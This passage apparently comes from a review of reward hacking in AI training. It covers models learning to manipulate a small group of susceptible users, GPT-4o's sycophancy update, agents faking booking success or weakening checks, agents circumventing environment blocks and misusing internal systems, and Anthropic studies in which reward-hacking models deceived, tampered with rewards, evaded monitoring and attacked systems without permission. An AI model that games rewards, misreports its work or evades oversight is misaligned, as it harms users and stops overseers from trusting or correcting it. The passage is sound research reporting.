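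The researchers then changed the simulated users so that only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received background information that hinted at which users these were, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly.

A made-up example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose ordinary users approve good advice 80 percent of the time and harmful encouragement 20 percent of the time, while susceptible users approve good advice 30 percent of the time and harmful encouragement 90 percent of the time.

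| Policy | Average approval if 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

The model can distinguish the groups, so the sensible majority gives it no incentive to treat the others well. The third policy scores only 1.2 points higher than the first, so someone watching only the average would see a slight improvement.

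Paid raters are usually safer in this respect, because a model has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still exploit mistakes that most raters share. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic's weekly rounds, described above, were an exception, because the workers talked to the model themselves and could reveal something about who they were.

### Filters and safety data

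Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into every round, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the data made up as much as three quarters of the training set.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking test, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

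In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour, yet a policy trained only on the conversations that passed still became harmful. The filter removed only the examples it could recognise as bad, which left the borderline ones, and the users' ratings kept pushing the policy towards harmful behaviour.

Standard tests often missed the problem too. Training on user feedback had little effect on scores for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) or toxic language. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, which could make a developer overconfident.

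These users were simulated by programs, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. In it, users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience and gave better ratings. The researchers did find similar effects in other models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that a model can learn through repeated training to find and exploit a small group of users, but they don't show how many real users would reward such behaviour.

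### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

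Changes that are harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that favour agreement score them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change moves 20 percent of the total weight to the signals that favour agreement, the frank answer still wins by 0.90 to 0.66. If three such changes move 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.

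Several checks could have stopped the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly |
| Tests for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because trials with users had positive results. But such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have listened more to them.

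The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

People noticed the fault here and restored an old policy, much as Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest a developer should be able to do. The reward learner didn't correct anything. Restoring the policy solved the immediate problem but left open what to do about the reward.

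OpenAI said in its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change could discourage flattery that users later regret, but a longer horizon can also give a system more incentive to change what users want, as in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

OpenAI also promised changes that don't depend on the reward. It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Williams and colleagues' results support his concern, though OpenAI had already said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The two kinds of feedback may therefore deserve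 different treatment, since a thumbs-down can reveal an error that a thumbs-up would hide.

### Other faults and repairs

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI explained in April 2026 that a reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Policies trained on that reward model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of these policies' answers to fine-tune new models, which learned to do the same.

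Correcting the reward model would not have been enough in this case, because the error had already spread to the training data. Even with a perfect reward model, the next round would have started from a policy trained on answers full of goblins. A developer who reuses a policy's answers for training therefore needs to know which reward that policy was trained with.

Developers also change training environments after finding that models exploit them. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub that let coding agents cheat. The agents then tried other commands to get round the block. For more than two months, OpenAI's models misused an internal software system during training. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the models' access, repaired the faults and continued training, but within days the models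 found another way to misuse the system.

These repairs removed particular opportunities to cheat but didn't undo what earlier training had reinforced, which may be why the models looked for other opportunities. Asking a finished model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it either. In one set of tests from 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a model exploited its task in 80 percent of attempts. The rate was still 80 percent when the instructions asked it not to cheat, and 95 percent when they asked it to use only methods the designers probably intended.

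Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions by Transluce, a research organisation. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2 percent of the sessions as severe cases. A user who believes a false report of success may approve the work, so the booking problem also occurs outside the laboratory. If a developer trained on that approval, the reward would encourage more false reports.

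### Limits of developers' accounts

None of these accounts has a control group. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it reversed the new thumbs-up reward signal, the memory changes and the newer data all at once. The recovery shows that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but not how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model that differed only in that signal, and its posts report no such comparison.

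Developers also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's posts describe the test results in words and give no measure of how sycophantic the model was before, during or after the episode. Outsiders can't check whether the fix worked equally well for all users, including small groups whose results an average would hide. A company has less reason to describe a fault that only its staff know about than one that millions of people have already seen.

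We can't tell how often developers find their mistakes by counting published corrections, because mistakes that nobody notices leave no record. Anyone can recognise a chatbot that flatters them or talks about goblins, but a persuasive wrong answer of the kind Wen and colleagues studied is harder to recognise, and the people it convinces won't complain. OpenAI's internal system was open to misuse for two months before a crash exposed the problem, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

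### Reward hacking in production training

Researchers can provide the missing comparison by deliberately training a model on faulty rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to exploit its rewards, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents describing them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where those exploits worked.

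The model learned to exploit the tasks and also began to misbehave elsewhere. According to Rogero's summary, deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research became much more common. Later RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. As in the tests by Williams and colleagues, the correction worked in the situations its training data covered, so a developer who checked only conversations would have thought it had succeeded.

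A remedy called inoculation prompting worked better. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model still exploits it, but is now following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce acting against what people asked for. This limits the harm from a bad reward without correcting the reward, and developers can also see which rewards have faults. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have found gaps in it, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

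Other researchers have only partly reproduced the wider misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They also trained a control group in the same way on tasks without the faults. When the instructions described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. When the models knew of the exploits only from invented documents, two of the four learned to use them.

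The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of bad behaviour over six tests. The highest average among the models that had only read the documents was 12.8 percent, but 10.8 of those points came from a single test, in which the model misbehaved 65 percent of the time. Its control version had also become somewhat worse, so the faulty rewards may not explain the whole increase. In two models, reading the documents increased misbehaviour even before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found.

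Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a higher penalty, one model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem properly, then exploited the reward. The penalty is meant to limit the damage from a bad reward, but it may make the exploitation harder to spot in the model's written reasoning.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained a model using reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to exploit rewards and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. Together with the British results, this suggests that wider misbehaviour depends on the model and the text it was trained on, as well as on the reward.

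Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later trained a much larger model, the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they consider the result a plausible picture of what could happen if a developer made little effort to find exploitable environments. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems without permission to get a better score, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, it never carried out unauthorised attacks in those simulations.

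When a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared well aligned. Like the model that exploited only 2 percent of users, it behaved badly only where bad behaviour had been rewarded in training. The researchers found no evidence that it had sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, which suggests that it was pursuing a high score on the current task and had no broader hostile aim. Ordinary tests of its behaviour would still have given little warning of the attacks.

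One of the researchers expects reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models improve. The researcher recommends that developers search their training environments for faults, monitor what models do during training, and use inoculation prompting to limit the effects of whatever they miss.
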